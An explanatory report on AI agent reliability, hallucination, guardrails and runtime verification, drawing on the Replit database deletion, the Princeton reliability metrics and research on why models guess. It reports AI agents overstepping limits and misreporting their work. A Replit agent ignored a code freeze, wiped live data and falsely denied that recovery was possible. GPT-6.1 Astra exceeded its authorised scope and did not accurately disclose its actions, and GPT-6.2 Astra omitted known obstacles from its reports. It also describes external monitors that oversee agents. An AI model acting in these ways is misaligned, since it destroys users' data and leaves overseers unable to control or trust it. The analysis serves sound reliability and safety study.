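# Reliability and Verifiability of AI Agents: Hallucination, Guardrails and Runtime Verification

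## An agent deletes a database: what reliability and verification mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as a database query or a payment, sees the result, and chooses again until the task ends. A mistake that would put a wrong sentence in a chatbot's reply can lead an agent to delete a customer's records, pay the wrong account or report work it never did.

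Two bodies of research deal with this problem. Reliability research, which borrows from safety engineering in aviation and nuclear power, measures how dependably an agent acts correctly, including how much its behaviour varies from run to run and how bad its failures are. Verification research looks for ways to check, without relying on the agent's own account, that a particular action, run or plan follows a written rule. It borrows from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs. An agent may be dependable enough for a job even if nobody can prove anything about it, and an agent proven to follow one rule may still fail at everything else.

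### The Replit incident of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about the work on X. Replit is a platform on which users describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. Serious trouble began on 17 July, the eighth day. In a post that TechTarget quotes, Lemkin complained that the agent had covered up bugs all day with fake data and reports, and had given a false account of a unit test (an automatic test of one small part of a program).

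Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", an order not to change anything on the live system. The agent still ran commands against the live database and wiped it. SaaStr says it lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent had received eleven separate warnings in capital letters not to make changes.

Lemkin then asked about recovering the data. The agent wrongly answered that this was impossible because it had "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin tried the rollback, Replit's function for restoring an earlier saved state, and it worked, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and its answer nearly prevented the recovery.

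Most of this story rests on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the central claim that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and he called this unacceptable. The agent's own explanation deserves much less weight, though some coverage treated it as a confession. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" at empty query results, and it rated the severity of the event at 95 out of 100, as Tom's Hardware reported. A language model produces an account of its motives in the same way as it produces any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about a plain fact. Empty results may well have come right before the deletion, but establishing that would require the record of commands, not the agent's account.

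SaaStr attributes the deletion to Replit's database setup. Each app at the time had a single database for both testing and live customer data, so an agent working on a test version had full control over the live records. SaaStr had not realised this. SFist (2025) reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund. Replit also began to give each app separate databases for development and production, a feature that started in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company extended its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation on backups, and announced a planning mode in which the user can discuss the project with the agent without it making changes.

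### Terms for describing what went wrong

Each action an agent takes is a tool call, which consists of a function's name and the arguments the model passes to it, such as a "run SQL" function and the text of a database command. A trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls and their results. A trace of Lemkin's session would contain the query, its empty result, the destructive command, the database it addressed, and that database's reply. Almost every possible check on an agent examines either a trace or a single call before it is added to the trace.

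The claim about the rollback is a hallucination, which is content that a model states or acts on as fact although nothing in its input, its tool results or the world supports it. Lemkin called it lying, but the definition of hallucination leaves out motive, which is hard to establish and doesn't change the user's loss. The agent could also have answered that it did not know whether a rollback would work. Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer or act because its confidence is too low. Abstention helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that the confidence it states matches how often it is right. The reason models guess when they could abstain lies in how developers train and score them.

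The freeze, for its part, was a rule. It becomes a specification once someone writes it precisely enough for a program to check. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, set the problem up as follows. An agent produces a plan π = (a₁, …, aₙ), a finite sequence of actions, each with the state of the world before it. A rule φ is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Checking means deciding whether π ⊨ φ, "the plan satisfies the rule", and one can do it before the plan runs, while it runs or afterwards. Three rules for the Replit case might look like this:

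- G(freeze → ¬write): at every step, if a freeze is on, the agent does not write to the production database. G stands for "at every step".
- ¬publish W approve: the agent publishes nothing until the user has approved, and if approval never comes, it never publishes. W is the "weak until".
- G(delete → F report): after every deletion, a report to the user follows at some point. F stands for "now or at some later step".

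The freeze rule and the approval rule are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A violation of a safety property occurs at a definite step. Once the trace contains a write during a freeze, for example, no later step can undo the violation. The reporting rule is a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. An unfinished trace cannot show that this rule was violated, because the report might still come.

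This matters a good deal for what a check can do. A program that sees each call before it runs can stop the forbidden write. It has nothing to stop in the case of the missing report, because an omission is not an action. There are two ways round this. One can wait for the task to end and then count a missing report as a violation, which is how temporal logic over finite traces treats it, and Dantas and colleagues use that version because plans are finite. Or one can add a deadline, say "within three steps of the deletion", and the rule turns into a safety property with a definite moment of failure. (The survey uses "safety property" more loosely, for any temporal formula that a plan should satisfy. The narrower meaning is the standard one and the more useful one here.)

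Even with a precise formula, a program can detect that a report was sent but can't verify that it was true unless it compares the report with the trace or queries the backup system. Other rules depend on quantities, such as "refund no more than the customer paid". For these, a checker can use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, strings and other data can be satisfied, and so whether any permitted value would break the rule.

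Runtime verification checks a system's trace, live or recorded, against a specification. Runtime enforcement also blocks or alters an action that violates the specification. Guardrail is the broadest term and means any automatic check, outside the agent's own reasoning, that can stop or change what the agent does. A guardrail may be a fixed rule or a guard model, which is a learned model that judges inputs, outputs or actions and, like any learned model, can make mistakes.

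### An instruction in the prompt and a constraint outside the model

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text. On each turn of the loop, the software gives the model its instructions, the conversation and the tool results so far, and the model uses all of this to produce the next action. An instruction in capital letters makes some actions less likely, but no separate component checked the chosen action against the instruction, so when the model produced a forbidden command anyway, the tool ran it. Eleven warnings may well make a forbidden command less likely than one warning does, but they don't add such a check.

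An enforced constraint works where the action takes effect. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read replica, a copy it can read but not change. Even if the model hallucinated, misread the task or ignored the freeze, a write to production would fail, provided the permissions are set correctly and the agent has no other route to the data.

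That proviso matters for two reasons, both found in the same documentation. First, when the user publishes the app, changes that the agent made to the structure of the development database, including removed tables and columns, are applied to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production and waits for approval, so the protection here depends on a person reading the warning. Second, an app may use stored connection details to reach a database that Replit does not manage, while the restriction, as Replit describes it, concerns the production database that Replit manages. After the changes, SaaStr wrote that a true code freeze had been impossible to enforce on the platform and that the planning mode did not seem to solve this. Separating the databases removes the worst consequence of a broken freeze, but it does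 not make the platform enforce the freeze.

Some checks involve judgement and fall between telling an agent in its prompt not to do something and withholding the permission to do it. OpenAI runs one on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a monitoring system that inspects the agent's reasoning and behaviour for signs that it has departed from the user's instructions, such as destructive changes that nobody requested, and can pause or end the activity. The monitor is outside the agent, so the agent cannot simply disregard it. But it has to detect a bad action in order to stop it, whereas a read-only copy of a database blocks changes without judging them. The monitor's advantage is that it can cover conduct for which no one has written a rule.

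Every such check also reduces the amount of work an agent finishes, and a single score doesn't show this. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks. It completes 80, follows all the rules in 75, and does both in 60. Its utility (the share of tasks completed) is 80%, its conformance (the share carried out without a violation) is 75%, and its safe success rate (the share completed correctly and without a violation) is 60%. An agent that refuses every task has 100% conformance and a safe success rate of zero. Dantas and colleagues treat the safe success rate as the main measure of enforcement because of a study of agents that carry out customer transactions. A checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues call for replication,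 so the figures may not hold elsewhere. They do illustrate how a guardrail can succeed at every individual block and still leave the user with almost no tasks completed within the rules.

### What small error rates do to long tasks

Because agents take many steps, a high success rate per step can still mean a low success rate per task. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Under these assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails a 70-step task about half the time, since 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.495.

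The formula can also be solved for the per-step accuracy needed to reach a target. To finish 95% of 70-step tasks, an agent needs p = 0.95^(1/70) ≈ 0.9993, or 99.93% accuracy per step. Its error rate has to fall from one in 100 steps to about one in 1,400. To finish 99.9% of these tasks, it can make only about one error in 70,000 steps.

The same calculation applies to the checks. A guardrail's false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs or actions that it flags. At a rate of 1% per action, a guardrail would interrupt about half of all runs of 70 harmless actions at least once, if the alarms are independent.

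Both assumptions behind pⁿ are simplifications, and they can mislead by a lot. Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks, for example, which violates the assumption of independence. If nine tasks in ten are routine, with 99.9% success per step, and the tenth is hard, with 90.9%, the average over all steps is still 99%, but the agent now completes about 84% of its 70-step tasks, nearly all of them routine. A user who can identify the hard tasks in advance can assign them to a person, while other users will learn which tasks were hard only from the failures.

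One error can also cause others. An agent that writes a false statement into its own record will read it again on the next turn and may build on it. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which five researchers sent to a US standards body, describes the same effect between agents, where one agent accepts another's faulty output as a premise. These later errors affect how much damage follows and how hard it is to repair, but not the chance of a flawless run, which the first error has already ruled out.

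Errors can often be repaired, so one error does not necessarily ruin the task. When code fails to compile, for example, it produces an error message and the agent tries again. If the agent or a check catches and fixes nine in ten errors, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the success rate over 70 steps rises from about 50% to about 93%. This is probably the strongest practical argument for checks that fall well short of proof. It applies only when an error can be undone and someone knows that it can. In Lemkin's case, the deletion turned out to be recoverable, and for a while the false statement that it was not was more dangerous than the deletion itself.

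So the calculation shows how demanding long tasks are, but it does not predict any particular agent's success. The Princeton researchers list how errors accumulate over long sessions as an open question, because current evaluations measure individual tasks.

### Does an agent's correctness have to be verifiable?

People who want more than a good track record point first to irreversible actions. Dantas and colleagues give a misconfigured deployment, a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorised payment as examples. A user can accept a known failure rate when mistakes can be cleaned up afterwards, but an irreversible action has to be checked before it happens, because a failure rate measured on past runs does not prevent the next mistake.

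Averages also hide rare disasters, because a success rate counts a deleted database and a badly formatted answer as one failure each. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the Replit deletion alongside a smaller case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without the confirmation that OpenAI's own safeguard required before purchases. Rare events are also hard to measure by testing. If an agent does something ruinous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 500 runs has only about a 5% chance of catching it. A rule that makes the action impossible works even if the action never occurred in testing.

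The remaining argument is about legal responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The Princeton researchers conclude from the case that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' output. A company in that position has an obvious interest in a trace and in rules to check it against, because it must answer for individual errors even if the model is usually right.

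There is a serious opposing case. Specifications are laborious to write and cover only what their writers foresaw. Models are also improving quickly. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's evaluations the model was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. The Princeton researchers themselves say that moderate reliability may be enough where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, and they credit this arrangement for the wide adoption of coding assistants. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks can be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. On this view, most of the trouble comes from leaving out the reviewer, so the sensible course is to put the reviewer back and wait for better models.

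The Replit case shows the limits of human review. Lemkin was at the keyboard day after day, complaining publicly about the agent's conduct, but it still deleted the database because the platform did not hold the command for his approval. A reviewer protects only against actions that wait for review. Making the agent wait at every step defeats much of the purpose of having one, but if it waits only at dangerous steps, a guardrail again has to decide which steps those are. The Princeton researchers expect fully autonomous work in critical infrastructure to require 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and they wrote in March 2026 that no agent came close. Their measurements end with models from late 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. They doubt that ordinary progress will close it because the last fractions of a percent are by far the hardest to remove, and that reason applies to newer models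 too.

More capable models are not always more obedient. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to the user. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was also better at finishing tasks where earlier ones stopped short, and Jain said that it was difficult to balance this persistence with staying in scope. That difficulty seems the most informative part, because an agent must push past obstacles to be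 useful on a long task, and it can treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

The episode offers evidence on both sides. OpenAI's internal tests found the problem and the company held the model back, as people who trust in testing would want. The press accounts give no failure rates, so they show the direction of the change but not its size. The released GPT-6 Astra also has a mixed record. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulation without OpenAI's standard safeguards and found that it sometimes carried on against targets after being told they were out of scope.

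OpenAI's response involved both kinds of remedy. To correct the model's behaviour, it planned to find the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right conduct, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Meanwhile, it had paused training of its most capable systems after security incidents and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Like Replit's read-only copy, that is a constraint outside the model.

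The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. OpenAI says it is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). This is a problem for human review, because a busy reviewer reads the agent's summary and seldom the whole trace. Lemkin came to a similar conclusion about his own case, telling Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database instead of relying on it.

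## Measuring reliability apart from success: the Princeton study

Two agents can have the same success rate but differ in reliability. Suppose each completes 80% of the tasks a company gives it. The first always succeeds at the same 80% and always fails at the rest, so the company soon learns which requests to send to a person. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, so nobody knows in advance which runs will fail.

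Repeated runs can distinguish an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks from one that has an 80% chance of solving each task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For the first agent, both are 80% whatever k is. For the second, with five independent attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%, while pass^5 is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick out a good attempt, such as by running tests on code. A refund desk is better measured by pass^k, because customers with the same claim should all get the same answer. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 together with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents do customer service.

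Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University built a larger set of measures on the same idea. They released a preprint covering 14 models in February 2026, then published a corrected version covering 15 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their main claim is that about two years of progress have made agents much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

### Four dimensions from safety engineering

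The researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries judge their systems, and found the same four concerns in each. Consistency means that a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions get worse, so aviation sensors have to pass tests at extreme temperatures. Predictability means that a system fails in ways engineers have foreseen, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of ways a reactor can fail. For agents, the study treats predictability as a matter of confidence, and asks whether an agent can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

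Safety, in the study's narrow sense, concerns how severe an agent's failures are. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours but tolerate minor faults more often. The study does not cover deliberate attacks or whether an agent's goals are acceptable.

Classical reliability engineering defines reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face or under what conditions it will run. Their scores describe behaviour on particular tests, so a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of a run without failure.

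### The twelve metrics

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Four of them measure consistency. For outcome consistency, the agent attempts each task K times, and p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed. Each task's score is (2p̂ − 1)², and the metric is the average over all tasks. An airline agent that approves a valid refund in three of five identical runs has p̂ = 0.6 and scores 0.2² = 0.04. Four successes in five would give 0.36. Five successes or five failures would give 1, because the metric measures only whether the outcomes agree.

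The February preprint used a different, faulty formula, according to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, Princeton University's online dashboard for the study. The old formula divided the variance of the outcomes by the largest variance possible at that success rate and subtracted the result from 1. But it calculated the variance of the outcomes with a correction meant for estimating a whole population's variance from a small sample. For pass/fail data, this correction makes the ratio K/(K−1) whenever the outcomes are mixed. With K = 5 runs, every mixed task therefore got 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which the software raised to zero. One failure in five counted the same as two in five, so the published score was in effect the share of tasks with unanimous outcomes. Four readers independently noticed the error.

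Two more metrics compare the agent's actions across runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Resource consistency measures how much the agent's use of money, time and tool calls varies. If these amounts typically vary by half their average, the score is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

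The three robustness metrics are ratios. Fault robustness is

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1),

where Acc₀ is accuracy under normal conditions and Acc_fault is accuracy when some tool calls fail. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Environment robustness uses the same ratio after changes to data formats and field names, and prompt robustness uses it after paraphrases of the instructions.

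For predictability, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration sorts the tasks into bins by stated confidence and compares the average confidence c̄ in each bin with the share of successes ȳ:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and N is the total. If an agent claims 90% confidence on every task and succeeds at 55%, it scores 0.65. Discrimination takes every pair of one success and one failure, and counts how often the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give. The two can come apart, since an agent that says 70% about everything and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination at all. The Brier score combines both, and equals 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

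The last two metrics cover safety. Compliance is conformance under another name, the share of tasks without a rule violation. Harm severity takes the worst violation in each offending task, weights it 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high, and subtracts the average weight from 1. The safety score combines them:

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

An agent that commits medium violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98 for safety. An agent that commits the most severe violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, although most companies would much prefer the first agent. The researchers know about this problem, so they leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint.

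### How the researchers ran the tests

The study uses two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions that people find easy (they get over 90% right) but that take an agent several steps of browsing, file reading or calculation. The study uses 165 of them and checks each answer against a reference. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows company policies and changes records in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. The study uses 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24. Such errors distort accuracy, and they also make an agent look overconfident when it solves a task but is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key.

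Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the temperature (the setting for randomness in the output) to zero, so that the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also repeated the tasks with altered data formats and with paraphrases that imitated hurried users' writing, including typos. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases and judged the traces for violations.

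In the fault test, the software injected faults into 20% of tool calls, but that figure overstates how often the agents saw errors. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls.

### Results by dimension

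Princeton University's dashboard gives every agent a score on each metric. The 15 agents range in accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0%.

| Metric | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 1.00 |
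| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The best outcome consistency, 0.87, means that between 14% and 20% of that agent's tasks succeeded in some of their five runs and failed in others. At 0.55, the share is between 47% and 70%. Every agent is also more consistent in the types of action it takes than in their order, so a company that reads the traces can expect the same tools from run to run, but not in the same order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

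Most agents score close to 1 for fault and environment robustness. But an injected fault reached the agent in only about one call in fifty, so the fault scores are weak evidence that agents can handle failing tools. The researchers also say that their disturbances cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice. Paraphrasing hurt performance more, mostly on GAIA. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to a small number of valid tool calls, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different web search.

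Calibration has improved a lot. Older models often reported high confidence in tasks they had failed, while Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, is if anything underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than their predecessors. It remains low even on τ-bench. Discarding the runs with the lowest confidence would hardly raise accuracy among the rest for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would show a modest gain. Weak discrimination is a serious obstacle to abstention, because an agent has to tell its failures from its successes to decline the right tasks.

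Newer models break fewer rules, and the most common violation is a wrong charge or refund. The study describes harm severity scores as generally high, meaning that most violations are mild or moderate. But the median agent on the dashboard scores 0.47, so its violations have an average weight of 0.53, slightly worse than medium. The weights are also lenient, because the study counts errors that the judge rates 6 to 8 out of 10 as medium. The judge's instructions describe that range, which covers exposed personal data and security problems, as high.

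### Does reliability lag behind capability?

The final version adds four models released between February and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are clearly more accurate than earlier models. Their reliability rose a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable than its predecessor. In *New Paper*, a post that accompanied the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they settled the list of metrics before the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

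However, the comparison is harder to interpret than it looks because accuracy and reliability are on different scales. An agent that gets one task in six right still has a reliability score of 0.69, partly because robustness makes up a third of the score and is near its maximum for almost every agent. A measure that starts at 0.69 cannot rise as steeply as one that starts at 0.17. Despite the difference in trend, more accurate agents also tend to be more reliable. The six most accurate are the six most reliable, and across all 15 agents the correlation between accuracy and reliability is about 0.92. On these two benchmarks, a buyer who picked the most accurate agent would also get one of the most reliable.

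The researchers say they designed the metrics so that gains in accuracy would not automatically raise reliability. The final formulas only partly achieve this. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would have a Brier score of 0.32 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.83 at 80%, although it would be no better at telling its successes from its failures. The least and most accurate agents in the study score 0.43 and 0.81. Some of the progress in calibration may therefore come from accuracy rising closer to the agents' stated confidence. The hypothetical agent's discrimination score would stay at 0.5 however accurate it became, and discrimination is the predictability metric that has improved least.

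Outcome consistency has had a similar problem since the correction. The new formula divides the variance by a fixed 0.25, whereas the old one was meant to adjust for the agent's success rate. As a result, an agent with 80% accuracy scores at least 0.36, while one with 50% accuracy can score zero. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but with only five runs it averages 0.2, because some tasks come out unanimous by luck.

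Above 50% accuracy, these links raise reliability as accuracy rises, so they can't explain why reliability has improved so little. If anything, they suggest that the part of reliability that doesn't depend on accuracy has improved even less than the overall score.

A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, recommended accepting the paper but raised several objections. The reviewer argued that weighting the dimensions equally makes little sense for a bank, which cares far more about harmful errors than about varying costs, and that the safety scores depend on a language model as judge, whose reliability is uncertain. The reviewer also asked whether the dimensions are correlated, in which case the overall score would count the same quality twice. This seems a moderate problem at most, since the correlation between consistency and predictability is about 0.4 on the dashboard's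 figures.

The final version concedes the points about weights and the judge, and advises users to adapt the weights to their own case. It answers the reviewer's other objection, that self-reported confidence is a poor measure, by pointing out that users of commercial models usually cannot see the internal probabilities. The agent's own statement is therefore the only confidence estimate they can easily get.

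The narrow choice of tests seems to me the more serious limitation for anyone who wants to generalise. 

The study used only two benchmarks, a small sample of what agents do, and ran each with a single scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools and runs the agent loop. Changing the scaffold can change results greatly. On CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than with the team's earlier scaffold.

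The GAIA runs behind the February preprint had several faults. The agent could access a file that contained the correct answer, the file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. It also failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. The team fixed these problems for the final version, so its figures are more trustworthy than the preprint's.

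Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They accept it for an agent that is never wrong, but current agents are far from that, and developers keep writing harder tests. In their post, they add that reliability may still be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. Extending their early results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect this because the last fractions of a percent are the hardest to gain. There isn't enough data yet to settle the question, and the newest model in the study dates from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

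How well the scores predict failures in real use also remains an open question. The study argues that its tests could have given early warning of the Replit deletion, for example by checking whether the agent still obeyed the prohibition when someone rephrased it. That is plausible, but it is a judgement in hindsight, and the study did not test Replit's agent.

The evidence is strongest that agents still produce different outcomes on a noticeable share of tasks when they repeat them, and that they are poor at telling which of their own runs have failed. The broader claim that overall reliability lags behind capability depends heavily on how one builds the scale.

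### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the time horizon of AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a given success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, the horizon is at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at 80%. Both horizons have risen from model to model, so agents are improving by the stricter standard too. But a user who needs an 80% success rate has to keep to tasks less than a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

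A constant error rate would account for some of this gap. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of work, as in the formula pⁿ, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 32% of the 50% horizon, or about 5 hours for a 16-hour horizon. The measured 3 hours is shorter, which fits the idea that errors cluster in hard tasks, some of them short. Starting from 3 hours at 80%, the same formula would put the 99% horizon at about 8 minutes. This extrapolates well outside the measured range, so it is only a rough indication of how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

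Neither horizon distinguishes between the two agents described at the start of this section. At its 80% horizon, a model might fail the same fifth of the tasks on every attempt or a different fifth each time.

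## Why models guess, and training them to abstain

The agents in the Princeton study were poor at telling which of their runs had failed. Language models also have a more basic tendency to answer when they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

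"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces models' false guesses to two stages of development. The first, pretraining, leads models to produce false statements even if every document in the training data is true. In the second, developers tune and select models using tests on which guessing scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

### How pretraining produces errors

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and so learns a probability for every text it might write. The proof shows that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

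The recognition test mixes two kinds of statement in equal parts: true ones, as they occur in the training data, and plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It calls a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Let err_IIV be the share of statements it misjudges (IIV stands for "is it valid"). Then the share of errors in what the model itself writes is

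err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V| / |E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares two totals: the probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold, and the probability that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of misjudging a statement. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. A true statement below the threshold adds to the error rate indirectly. If δ is small, the model gives the region below the threshold about as much probability as the data do. Little of that can go to the true statements in that region, since they are few and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

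A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If δ is near zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will get at least 19% of its own statements wrong. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would help the model predict the text, training would make that change. A small δ is a form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities the model gives to texts, not the confidence it states.

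Models learn spelling because it follows patterns, and country capitals because they appear often in the training data. A birthday that appears in a single obituary follows no pattern and isn't repeated. In a simplified setting where every question has one random answer, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts seen once matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The exact bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 12 percentage points with a million examples and 1.5 with a hundred million.

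The result still holds when the training data contain admissions of ignorance. A calibrated model has to give dates about as often as the documents do, and it will give dates for some people whose birthdays it never saw.

Models also hallucinate about facts that appear more than once in their training data. They are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually get many mentions. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain letter-counting errors the same way. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it processes text in chunks of several letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the one D.

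### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and accurate, which removes many errors. This training could also teach them to say "I don't know". But on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where software agents get credit only if their code passes the tests.

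*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post about the paper, illustrates the effect with two of the company's models from that year. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. For every hundred questions, o4-mini gave two more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones, yet it would still rank above the newer model on a leaderboard sorted by accuracy.

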